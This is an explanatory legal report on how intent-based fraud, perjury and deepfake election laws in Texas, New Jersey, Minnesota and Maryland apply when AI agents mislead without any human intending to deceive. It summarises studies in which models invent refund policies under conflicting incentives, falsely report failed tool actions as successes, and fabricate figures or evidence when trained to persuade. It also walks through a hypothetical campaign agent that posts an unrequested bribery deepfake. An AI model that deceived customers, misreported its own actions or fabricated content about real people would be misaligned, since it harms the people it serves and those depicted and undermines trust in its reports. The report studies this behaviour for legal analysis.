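# Laws that define deceptive content by intent, applied when no human meant to deceive

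## What the law means by intent, and how AI can mislead without it

Fraud statutes, election laws and the newer laws on deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video that falsely show a person saying or doing something) commonly require that someone meant to deceive an audience, or at least knew that the content was false. Lawyers call the required guilty state of mind *scienter*. This requirement is based on the assumption, which hardly needed defending until recently, that a false message has a human author who either knew it was false or made an honest mistake.

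That assumption may not hold for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or publishing, with little supervision. An agent can present the public with a false statement or a fabricated video even if nobody who built it, provided it or assigned it a task wanted to mislead anyone. A court applying an intent-based law to such a case has to look for an intent to deceive that perhaps nobody had.

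### Five levels of fault

American lawyers usually classify states of mind using the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute from the American Law Institute. Federal statutes don't use uniform terms, but federal courts sometimes look to the Code for guidance, according to *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026), a paper from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress. The paper illustrates the Code's four mental states with patrons and their glasses at a rooftop restaurant, an example this report also uses for strict liability.

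The highest level of culpability is intent, which the Code calls purpose. A patron acts with purpose when throwing a glass at a fan of the opposing team below, hoping to hit that fan. Hitting someone is what the Code calls the thrower's "conscious object". The next level down is knowledge. A patron acts with knowledge when dropping a glass onto the crowd with no particular wish to hit anyone, but practically certain that it will.

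A reckless patron sets the glass on the ledge, realises there is a substantial risk that it will be knocked off, and leaves it there. Someone then bumps it, and it strikes a person below. Under the Code, the risk must also be unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A negligent patron might leave the glass in the same place, with the same result, but never think about the danger, although a reasonable person would. The Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care for a criminal conviction, but an ordinary failure to take reasonable care is usually enough in civil cases, where an injured person sues for compensation.

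Under strict liability, the patron's state of mind doesn't matter. If the city fined anyone whose glass fell from a roof, a patron who had put the glass in the middle of a heavy table would owe the fine even if a freak gust blew it off. Strict liability crimes generally concern things such as explosives and toxic substances, whose owners can expect regulation. The Code allows strict liability mainly for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended to impose it.

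Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who needs to show recklessness may prove intent instead. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code's default is recklessness. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe the opposite. A publisher who strongly suspects that a clip is fake therefore cannot avoid having knowledge by declining to check.

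A single offence may combine several of these levels. According to Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, federal cases regularly raise the question of which mental requirement applies to which element of an offence. Deceptive content involves at least two elements. The first is falsity, a fact about the content that a person may or may not know. The second is the false belief, a result in somebody's mind that a person may or may not aim for. A satirist who makes a fake video knows that it is false but wants nobody to believe it, and so does not intend to deceive. Neither does a volunteer who forwards the same video in good faith, wanting people to believe it but not knowing that it is false.

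### Where a statute puts the intent

Legislators can require intent in the definition of the content, in the prohibited act, or only for the penalty. Their choice determines how much of the law still applies when there is no intent.

An intent requirement has the most drastic effect when it is part of the definition. The definition of "deep fake video" in the Texas Legislature's *Election Code* requires that the video be "created with the intent to deceive". A video made without that intent is not legally a deepfake, however convincing it looks. If a legislature uses the same term to impose other duties, such as labelling the video, removing it or compensating the person it depicts, those duties do not apply either.

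In perjury, the mental element is part of the act. A prosecutor in England and Wales must prove that the witness knew the statement was false or believed it untrue, as the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains. An honestly mistaken witness gives false testimony but does not commit perjury. A few words of drafting can determine whether a deepfake law puts intent in the act or in the definition. Talarico's *H.B. No. 2795*, a Texas bill of 2025, would have removed the phrase about intent to deceive from the definition of a deepfake and required that intent of the offender instead. The current code does not contain the amendment. A defendant without the intent would escape conviction under either wording, but under Talarico's the video would still legally be a deepfake, so a legislator could later use the term in a takedown rule without rewriting it.

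In copyright law, intent affects the penalty. Infringement needs no intent, but "willful" infringement raises the maximum statutory damages to $150,000 per work (Ayres and Balkin, 2024, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*). The *Model Penal Code* has a similar rule for offences whose grade depends on the offender's state of mind. The conviction is for the lowest grade that the proven mental state supports. Under rules like these, someone is still liable when intent is missing, but the penalty is lower.

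### Three routes to unintended deception

The simplest way AI can mislead without intent is by getting facts wrong. Language models produce fluent but false statements, which engineers call hallucinations. The Law Commission notes numerous cases of lawyers who relied on AI research and cited non-existent authorities in court. Ayres and Balkin imagine someone asking a model to list a named person's crimes and receiving a list of invented crimes, complete with dates. In such cases, there may be no human who knows the statement is false, and the user is often the first person misled. Any fault lies in failing to design, test or check with enough care.

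Using a misleading tactic to pursue an innocent goal is different, because the system has the correct information but produces output that contradicts it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the example of an agent instructed to boost a user's social media account. The agent finds that disinformation attracts views, so it posts a lot of it.

An AI customer-service agent that wrongly refuses a refund may be deceiving the customer or may have misread the policy, and the two can look identical from outside. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), by researchers at Notre Dame, Columbia, Georgia Tech and MIT, describes a test to separate them. The researchers first gave each model the company's policy and the customer's record and asked, in neutral terms, what the customer was entitled to. They counted only the cases that the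 model got right. The same model then dealt with a simulated customer under a private business objective that favoured refusing, with no instruction to lie. In one illustration, the agent denies a refund by inventing a policy about opened packages. Across eighteen models, the average rate of false claims was about 24 to 25%. GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of the cases. When the researchers explicitly told the models to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation, the average rose to around 69%.

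This is good evidence that a model can make false claims without being told to. It is weaker evidence about innocent goals, since a company that presses its agent to avoid refunds has already given it a goal that conflicts with the customer's interests. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the innocent case. It uses 1,532 workplace tasks in two versions. The neutral version contained only routine requirements, and the other added pressure, an incentive, a chance to avoid being checked or a conflict between goals. The relevant facts were available to the agent in both versions, so ignorance could not explain a false report. For example, an agent might receive a file-not-found error and then report that the download succeeded.

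In long workflows, the average rate of deception across nine models was about 31% under neutral instructions and 87% with an inducement. In tasks where the agent used tools and reported the outcome, the rates were about 10% and 51%. Another AI model did the grading and agreed with human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Xu and colleagues stacked inducements on a single model, Claude Opus 5. Deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They tested only one model and one order of stacking, so the result may not generalise. If it does, an ordinary-looking instruction would carry more risk of deception than a plainly suspicious one while giving a prosecutor much less evidence of intent, which would be a problem for intent-based law. The researchers use "deception" and "knows"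 to describe the model's behaviour under test, and scholars disagree about whether the law should treat such behaviour as intent.

The remaining way AI can mislead without intent is by producing content that goes beyond what the user asked for. The Independent reported on a test by The Verge of Grok Imagine, the image and video generator of Elon Musk's company xAI. The tester asked for Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival and got a nude deepfake. The prompt did not mention nudity, but the tester had also chosen a preset labelled "spicy", which weakens the example. A user normally sees the output before anyone else does, and whoever posts it after looking at it knows what it shows. An agent that can publish, however, can post the output before the user sees it. Krook makes a similar point about defamatory images, which an agent can send to a journalist or put online as soon as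 it has made them.

### Who could answer for it

Every case of this kind involves a developer, who builds the model, a deployer, who puts it to use in a service or business, and a user, who gives it a task. The Law Commission's account of the supply chain also includes firms that collect training data, adapt a model to a specialised job or write the software around it. A single company may fill several of these roles.

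In England and Wales, an AI system cannot itself be sued or prosecuted because it has no legal personality, the Law Commission explains. AI systems also lack legal personality in the United States, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to keep it that way. Tennessee lawmakers took up their measure in 2025 and enacted it in April 2026. It excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to a summary on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

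Companies are legal persons, but they have no minds either, so for most offences a court in England and Wales must attribute to the company the acts and state of mind of a suitable human being, usually someone senior. If no human being had the required knowledge, the court has no such knowledge to attribute to the company. The result may be what the Law Commission calls a "liability gap", where no natural or legal person is liable for a harm.

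Krook illustrates this with an agent that commits a crime in pursuit of a lawful goal. The user who gave the prompt and the developer who wrote the code are not liable because neither had criminal intent, and the law cannot punish the agent. This reasoning holds for crimes that require intent, but a user or developer without intent may still have been reckless or negligent, and strict liability would make intent irrelevant. The Law Commission cautions that many harms caused by people also leave no one liable, so a gap calls for reform only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

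### A campaign video that nobody ordered

Suppose that three weeks before a mayoral election, a campaign tells an AI agent to win over undecided voters. The agent has access to a video generator and the campaign's social media accounts. Without being asked, it makes and posts a realistic video of the rival candidate taking a bribe, which never happened. Nobody at the campaign or the company that developed the agent knew about the video. The campaign is both deployer and user because it put the agent to work in its own operation and one of its staff typed the instruction.

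The campaign's purpose was to gain votes, and some election offences require a purpose of that kind. But it did not aim to make anyone believe a falsehood, and it did not know the video was false because it did not know the video existed. Recklessness is harder to rule out. Staff who had seen the agent invent an endorsement the week before might well have been aware of a serious risk and gone ahead anyway, whereas staff who thought it was a scheduling and copywriting tool probably were not aware of one. Negligence depends on whether the campaign took the precautions a reasonable campaign would have taken, such as having a person approve each post. Under strict liability, the only remaining question would be whether the rule applies to the campaign, the developer or both.

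All of this concerns the time before anyone notices. A campaign that finds the video and leaves it up knows what it is publishing.

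## Texas: intent inside the definition of a deepfake

A campaign that found the bribery video and chose to leave it online would probably not commit Texas's deepfake offence, even if its staff now knew the video was false and wanted voters to believe it. The Texas Election Code requires an intent to deceive when the video is created, and no human had that intent then.

### One offence, two intents

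Guidry, in *TEXAS DID IT FIRST*, describes the 2019 Texas statute as the first state law on deepfakes in elections and sets out its text. Under section 255.004(d), a person commits an offence by creating a "deep fake video" and causing its publication or distribution within 30 days of an election, "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". Section 255.004(e) defines a deep fake video as one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that never took place. The maximum penalty is a year in jail, according to the television station KEYT.

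Taken apart, the two subsections give a prosecutor six things to prove:

- The item is a video. Cloned voices, still images and text fall outside the offence, and Guidry notes that a speaker at a Texas House committee hearing in April 2024 wanted it widened for that reason.
- It appears to show a real person performing an action that did not happen.
- There was an intent to deceive behind its creation. The definition does not specify whose.
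- The defendant created it.
- The defendant also caused its publication or distribution in the 30 days before an election. Since the offence requires both acts, a volunteer who merely forwards someone else's fake does not commit it.
- The defendant meant to injure a candidate or influence the result.

The statute therefore tests intent twice, and a person can meet one test without meeting the other. A satirist may want to influence the election but has no intent to deceive, so the satirist's fake video is not a deep fake. Someone who fakes a video of a candidate to win a bet about how gullible his friends are has made a deep fake, but he commits no offence because he does not intend to influence the election.

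In September 2026, two candidates for lieutenant governor of Texas disputed whether campaign ads met these elements. Leggio (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*, reports that Goodwin, the Democrat, went to the Travis County Sheriff's Office over two ads from the Republican incumbent's campaign that contained AI-generated videos of her. Her affidavit accused Patrick of intending "to deceive Texans, injure a candidate, or influence the result of an election". Her wording is looser than the statute, which requires an intent to deceive plus one of the other two aims. Patrick's spokesman called the ads "an obvious parody", which amounts to denying any intent to deceive, and added that the campaign had not published them within 30 days of the election. Goodwin pointed to in-person early voting, due to begin exactly 30 days after she filed her complaint, although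 election day was more than six weeks away.

The time limit had already mattered that spring, when a deepfake ad targeted James Talarico, whose bill to amend the statute had failed the year before. KEYT pointed out that the Texas law applies only in the month before an election.

### Models trained to win votes

A campaign that uses an AI agent to persuade undecided voters intends to influence the election. It may not intend to deceive anyone, but an agent that learns only from what voters like can start making things up. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this at Stanford University with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

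Each model wrote campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, and social media posts from news articles. It was told to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source. In the election task, the model wrote two speeches per biography, and twenty simulated voters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the speech that the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' comments on both speeches. Neither method rewarded a false statement for being false. They trained on 1,024 biographies and tested on another 1,024, and did the same with the products and articles.

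To measure disinformation, El and Zou asked a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, whether a speech or post contained numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the source text. They also used GPT-4o to check the sales pitches for conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. The table gives the results with text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of the simulated choices exceeded 50% in contests against its untrained version.

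| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election speeches | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Election speeches | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

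Election disinformation rose by about a quarter in both models, or one or two extra speeches in every hundred. Populist language rose by 12% for Qwen and 8.5% for Llama. The paper's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback and the disinformation figure comes from Qwen without it.

The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. One post changed the reported death toll of a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, from 78 to 80. On the same task, Llama won more likes while inventing fewer figures, so training for popularity does not always make a model less accurate.

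The measure is crude for legal purposes. It would count a speech that added a true statistic from elsewhere as disinformation, but would miss one that falsely accused an opponent of taking bribes if it contained no numbers. El and Zou compared the election measure with human labels on only twenty examples, and the two agreed on eighteen.

The simulated voters are a bigger weakness. They are characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and they see only the two speeches. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still gained votes and populist language rose by 19%, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. Real people took part only in the sales task, where they preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 choices. El and Zou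 acknowledge that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise fabrications.

The size of the effect on voters is therefore very uncertain. The legal point requires only that some of these models invented more figures after training that rewarded votes alone, although they were instructed to be faithful and nobody involved intended to deceive a voter. A campaign that had read the paper and still trained its model this way might be reckless, but recklessness does not satisfy the Texas definition.

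### Who created the bribery video, and with what intent

The agent's video of the rival candidate taking a bribe meets the easier parts of the Texas test. It shows a real person doing something that never happened, it went online three weeks before the vote, and the campaign wanted to influence the result. The remaining questions are whether the campaign "creates" the video and whether the video was "created with the intent to deceive".

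A prosecutor could argue that the campaign created the video, much as a person creates a letter with a word processor, because it gave the agent a video generator and told it to win votes. The wording of the offence counts against this. In adjacent clauses, the legislature used "creates" for making the video and "causes" for publishing it. In *Ex parte Stafford* (2024), on a neighbouring subsection, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals repeated the rule that courts should give effect to each word of a statute where they reasonably can. If "creates" already covered causing a video to exist, the legislature would have had no reason to word the two clauses differently. This is a respectable argument for the defence, though a court might find it too convenient for a campaign that had supplied the video generator.

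Even if the prosecutor wins on that point, the definition still requires an intent to deceive. Because the phrase doesn't specify whose intent, a literal reading could include the agent's own purpose. A court that adopted this reading would first have to determine the agent's purpose, and recent work suggests that would be hard.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played the juror, and almost all of the reward came from moving the juror towards conviction. The prosecutor was supposed to rely only on the evidence in the record. When the juror started out sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

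The researchers then showed the model its inventions and asked whether each one was true, both outside the trial and in the prosecutor's role. The model recognised some as false, which the researchers call deception, and accepted others as true, which they call hallucination. As training went on, the model became worse at spotting its inventions, even though they became easier to spot, and it made more mistakes in the role than outside it. A court that counted the agent's purpose would have to separate the two kinds of fabrication, though the same training produced both. Even a correct answer would show only that the model could tell the claim was false, which is closer to knowledge than to intent.

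The legal objection is more serious. If the agent's purpose could make the video a deep fake, the campaign would be guilty because it wanted to win and its software aimed to deceive, even though no human meant to mislead anyone. A criminal court is unlikely to accept that result without a much clearer statute.

Once the staff discover the video, they know that it is false, and if they leave it up because it is working, they intend voters to be deceived. But the definition depends on the intent at creation, so their later decision does not make the video a deepfake. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the staff trimmed the clip, added a caption and posted the result, because they would then arguably have created a video of their own with intent to deceive. Leaving the original online or reposting it unchanged probably falls outside this offence, although other laws, such as defamation,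 might still apply.

### Why Texas may need the intent to deceive

The simplest fix would be to delete the phrase "intent to deceive" from the definition, but that might make the statute unconstitutional. Guidry argues that the phrase is "crucial" because it limits the offence to malicious fakes and excludes parody and satire. The later ruling by the state's highest criminal court in *Ex parte Stafford* strengthens this argument.

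The case concerned subsection (b) of the same section, which does not deal with deepfakes. It made it an offence to knowingly misrepresent the source of a campaign communication, with the same intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Prosecutors charged John Stafford, a Democratic activist, over text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign in local races. The trial court refused to dismiss the case. The court of appeals in Dallas held the subsection unconstitutional in 2023. The court did not think the required mental states cured the problem, according to the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex Parte* (2023). On 4 September 2024 the Court of Criminal Appeals affirmed, holding that subsection (b) violates the First Amendment on its face. Six of the nine judges supported the majority opinion, two more concurred in the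 result, and Judge Kevin Yeary dissented.

Because subsection (b) restricted political speech by its content, Texas had to show that the subsection was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The majority accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in preventing dishonest conduct that harms elections. But it found the subsection far too broad, partly because of the intent requirement it shares with the deepfake offence. The majority wrote that influencing elections "is the essence of political speech", so requiring an intent to influence them rules out almost nothing. Even a reminder to vote on Saturday would meet the requirement. The majority also objected that the subsection covered true statements and parody and did not require a falsehood to be material.

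The court did not rule on the deepfake offence, which remains in force. That offence is narrower, since it covers only depictions of things that did not happen and requires an intent to deceive. Without that intent requirement, it would punish false speech meant to influence an election, and the majority thought the First Amendment probably protects much of that speech. According to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024), Yeary, who dissented, thought it at least arguable that attributing a message to a false source is a kind of fraud, which the Constitution does not protect. On either view, Texas is least likely to violate the First Amendment when it punishes people who mean to deceive.

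This is also a reason not to count the agent's purpose in the bribery case. If it counted, the campaign's own intent would be only to influence the election, which the majority regarded as hardly any limit.

### The redraft that failed

In 2025, *S.B. No. 893*, a Texas Senate bill by Senators Johnson and Kolkhorst, proposed moving the intent to deceive from the definition of a deep fake video to the offence, beside the intent to injure a candidate or influence an election's result. It changed the definition in the same way as Talarico's House bill. It also covered anyone who "causes to be created" a deep fake, dropped the 30-day limit, added a lesser offence for altered images, and exempted videos that a reasonable viewer would recognise as satire.

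The Senate Research Center's *Texas Senate Bill SB893 Introduced / Analysis* (2025) presents the bill mainly as a response to altered images and gives no reason for moving the intent requirement. Its summary of the existing definition even omits the intent to deceive. It would therefore be a mistake to read the change as a considered answer to AI agents.

The bill did not become law. A Senate committee approved a revised version by 11 votes to 0 on 17 March, according to the Texas Legislature's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 893* (2025), and the full Senate passed the bill unanimously that month. The House Elections Committee had not scheduled a hearing by the end of April (The Texas Tribune, 2025). A month later, The Texas Tribune's *Once again, Texas Legislature unlikely to pass ethics legislation this year* (2025) described a bill on deepfake video and audio, apparently this one, as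 being in "legislative purgatory". LegiPlex's tracking page, *Texas Senate Bill SB893* (2025), lists no date for a House vote, and Leggio's account of the law in September 2026 still includes the 2019 definition. A bill to require disclosure of AI in political ads also failed, passing the House but stalling in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

If S.B. 893 had passed, the agent's purpose would not have mattered in the case of the bribery video, because the offence required the intent of a "person". The words "causes to be created" would also have made it much harder for the campaign to argue that it had not made the video. But the campaign would still have escaped conviction, because it had not meant to deceive anyone. That might have remained true even after the campaign discovered that the video was deceptive. On a strict reading, the bill required a person to intend to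 deceive both when creating the video, or causing its creation, and when publishing it.

The bill would also have let a person depicted in a deep fake ask a court for an injunction, an order to prevent further violations. But this would have applied only to media created or distributed "in violation of this section", and a violation required an intent to deceive. Since no one had that intent, the rival candidate could not have obtained an injunction under the bill.

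The committee's version covered only images and videos. The version the Senate passed added deep fake audio recordings and brought intent back into the definition, describing them as recordings "created with the intent to deceive". Under that version, if the agent had cloned the rival's voice for a phone call instead of making a video, whose intent counted would have been as unclear as it is today.

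Another 2025 proposal, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 556*, would have made the definition depend even more heavily on intent. It covered images, audio, video, radio broadcasts and written text made with generative AI or other software, and it dropped the requirement that the material appear to show a real person doing something that did not happen. The definition kept the intent to deceive, and only that intent would have distinguished forbidden text from other computer-generated campaign material. El and Zou's election speeches were in a medium that the bill covered, but it would not have applied to them because nobody intended them to deceive.

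### New Jersey's division of the work

New Jersey's 2025 deepfake law is not limited to elections, and it separates the nature of the media from the purpose of the person using it. Its legislative findings describe deceptive media by their appearance, as realistic and convincing depictions of events, conduct or statements that never happened. The act makes it a crime to create, solicit, disclose or use such media for the purpose of attempting or furthering another crime or offence. The findings recognise valid uses such as satire, news reporting and research, and a person with one of those aims lacks the criminal purpose however realistic the video is.

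That purpose differs from an intent to deceive. Someone who circulates a fake sexual image to harass a person can have the purpose New Jersey requires without caring whether anyone believes the image. Wanting to fool people is not enough unless it serves some further offence.

In the bribery case, the video would match New Jersey's description of deceptive media from the start, whatever the agent was trying to do. The campaign would probably escape liability for creating it, because it wanted votes and had no criminal purpose. The findings tie the civil remedy for victims to the same conduct, so the rival would probably have no claim under this law either. Unlike Texas, New Jersey treats later use as a separate basis for liability. A staff member who found the video and used it to blackmail the rival into withdrawing could be guilty of that use, even though no human meant harm when the agent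 made it.

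## Minnesota, Maryland, California and Hawaii: election laws with other mental states

By July 2026, Texas and 30 other states had enacted laws on AI-generated election content, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Maine, Tennessee, Vermont, Maryland and Louisiana passed bills between March and June of that year, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. In August, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* put the number of states with laws in effect at 29, because federal courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's.

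A Montana ruling has not changed that count. On 16 September 2026, a federal judge stopped officials from enforcing the state's deepfake law against one political committee and its treasurer, a former legislator. The committee had altered photos of candidates on its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The law still applies to everyone else.

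For a video that nobody meant to be deceptive, it is more useful to sort these statutes by what the government must prove about someone's state of mind than by whether they ban deepfakes or require a label, as lawyers usually do.

| Mental state | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Texas: intent to deceive when the video is created | In force |
| Knowledge | Maryland: "election disinformation", which someone spreads knowingly and deliberately | In force |
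| Recklessness | Hawaii: reckless distribution, in reckless disregard of the risk to a candidate or to voting | Permanently blocked |
| Negligence ("should have known") | Minnesota's law of 2023 | Raised to recklessness in 2024 |
| None: a duty to label | New Mexico: a label on political ads that contain AI deepfakes | In force |

MultiState reports that some states still apply a negligence standard, penalising distributors who should have known that content was fabricated. The law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) describes labelling laws as the most common type and gives New Mexico as an example. In its simplest form, a labelling duty depends only on what the ad contains, so a campaign could breach it without knowing that its AI agent had run an ad.

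### Minnesota: knowing it is fake and wanting to win

Minnesota's law contains two separate mental elements, and neither is an intent to deceive. Under the original text, Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023), a prosecutor had to prove that:

- The item was a "deep fake", meaning a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it showed someone saying or doing what they had not said or done. Its production also had to depend substantially on technical means and not on a human impersonator.
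- The defendant disseminated it, or agreed to. Making a deep fake and keeping it private was not an offence.
- The defendant knew or "reasonably should know" that the item was a deep fake.
- The person depicted had not consented.
- The dissemination was intended to injure a candidate or to sway the election's outcome.
- It took place within 90 days before an election.

Whether an item counts as a deep fake depends on how it would strike a reasonable person, whatever its maker wanted. The mental elements concern the person who spreads it. Someone who shares a fake bribery clip to defeat the candidate, believing it is real, intends to influence the election but does not know the clip is fake. In 2023 that person's guilt depended on whether a reasonable person would have realized it was fake. A teacher who shows the same clip in a media literacy class knows it is fake but is not trying to influence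 anything. Someone who posts it to hurt the candidate, assuming everyone will realize it is a joke, could be guilty without wanting to fool anyone if a reasonable viewer would be fooled.

In 2024 the legislature raised the mental state required for the offence. The amending act, reproduced in AGORA's *Minnesota House Bill 4772*, replaced "reasonably should know" with "acts with reckless disregard about whether" the item is a deep fake. Since 1 July 2024, therefore, a person who carelessly shares a deep fake without ever suspecting it is one has committed no offence.

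The same act changed the time limits, so the offence now covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts. Under the current text, Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, a first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A convicted candidate for state or local office also forfeits the nomination or the office.

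The change from negligence to recklessness is easy to miss. The Minnesota Secretary of State's public guide, *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), gives the older negligence standard. Even the federal appeals court that reviewed a challenge to the law wrote that the 2024 amendments changed only timing and penalties.

### Two challenges, and no ruling on free speech

That challenge arose from an AI-generated video that Christopher Kohls, a political commentator, posted in July 2024. In it, Vice President Kamala Harris appeared to say things she had never said. Kohls labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was parody, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, shared Musk's post, also without a label. Kohls and Franson then sued to block the Minnesota law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment.

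On 9 February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against both without deciding whether the law is constitutional. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a legal injury that would entitle him to sue, because a reasonable person would not mistake a labelled parody for the real thing. Franson had standing, since the unlabelled version might well fool people. According to evidence in the case, a sitting governor and a sitting senator had found the video realistic. An effects-based definition can thus exclude a video in one post and arguably include the same video in another, even though its maker's purpose is the same.

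Franson lost because she waited too long. She had voted for the law in May 2023 and waited more than sixteen months to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the case. The court misdescribed the 2024 amendments, but this probably did not affect the outcome, because the new mental state narrowed the offence and her posts had arguably been illegal from the start. When her lawyers said they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide.

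The case also involved an unintended deception. Professor Jeff Hancock, one of the state's experts, filed a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes that cited a nonexistent journal article. ChatGPT had invented it, and Hancock admitted he had not reviewed the draft closely enough, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, excluded the declaration. The institute adds that the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the appeal and that the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a similar one from Musk's company X Corp.

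X sued in 2025, arguing that the Minnesota law violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that Judge Provinzino paused the constitutional claims in July 2025 because of the Kohls appeal. The judge dismissed the Section 230 claim that December. The First Amendment claim survived but remained on hold, according to FindLaw.

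The claim was dismissed because X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, so it faced no realistic threat of prosecution. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes Provinzino's description of the company as "agnostic about a user's motivation". A developer whose agent posts a fake video could make the same argument, perhaps more strongly, since the developer may not even know that an election is taking place. Requiring intent to influence the result therefore protects a company that spreads deepfakes through indifference.

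### Maryland: different remedies for different mental states

Maryland's Senate Bill 141, in force since 1 June 2026, covers two kinds of content, one of which is false information about voting. The state's code already divided such information into two categories. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) defines "election misinformation" as incorrect or misleading information about the time, place or manner of an election, its results, or voting rights. It defines "election disinformation" as the same material spread "knowingly and deliberately". If an AI agent mistakenly gives voters the wrong polling date, it produces misinformation, which becomes disinformation only if someone knowingly and deliberately spreads it.

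Under the new act, the mental state that must be proved depends on the remedy. On a credible report of misinformation or disinformation, the State Administrator of Elections must publish a correction and may ask a court to order the material's removal from an online platform. Neither step requires proof of anyone's state of mind, but the administrator cannot seek the order against a platform for content that somebody else posted. The State Board of Elections can also sue for damages if it has spent money correcting the falsehood. It must then show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant created, used or spread disinformation, or spread misinformation "with reckless disregard".

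The act also creates a crime for deepfakes. A person commits it by creating, using or disseminating a deepfake, "knowingly or with reckless disregard", to produce materially false information. The offence also requires that the person intend to use the deepfake for one of several purposes, such as influencing how someone votes, and that the conduct harm, or be intended to harm, a voter, potential voter or petition. It applies all year round, and the maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. Satire and parody are exempt.

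Maryland's offence has no separate requirement of intent to deceive voters, although Wiley describes the law as a ban on impersonation intended to deceive them. Unlike Minnesota's law, which requires recklessness about whether the item is a deep fake, Maryland's doesn't specify what the defendant must be reckless about, so a court might apply the recklessness requirement to the fakery, the falsehood or both.

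No court appears to have ruled on the Maryland act yet. Wiley notes that only the state can enforce it, so a candidate depicted in a deepfake cannot sue under it.

### The bribery video in Minnesota and Maryland

Suppose that in Minnesota, the campaign's AI agent posts its video of the rival taking a bribe. Under state law, the video is a deep fake as soon as it is made, because it looks real and shows something that never happened. The rival did not consent, and the agent posts the video three weeks before the vote, which would normally be within the absentee voting period.

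The campaign's liability before anyone notices the video is less certain. A prosecutor would first have to show that the campaign disseminated it. This is plausible, since the campaign let the agent post from the campaign's accounts, but the statute does not address software that posts by itself.

The next argument is recklessness, which is easiest to make if staff had already seen the agent invent an endorsement. The defence would reply that the statute requires recklessness about whether "the item being disseminated" is a deep fake, which seems to imply that the defendant has a particular item in mind. A campaign that doesn't know a video exists can hardly disregard signs that it is fake.

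Intent to influence the election looks easier to prove, because that was the purpose of the agent's task. But the *dissemination* must be made with that intent, and nobody at the campaign decided to disseminate this clip. A prosecutor would have to argue that the general instruction to win votes carried over to every post the agent made. That case would be hard to win, but unlike in Texas, the definition does not rule it out.

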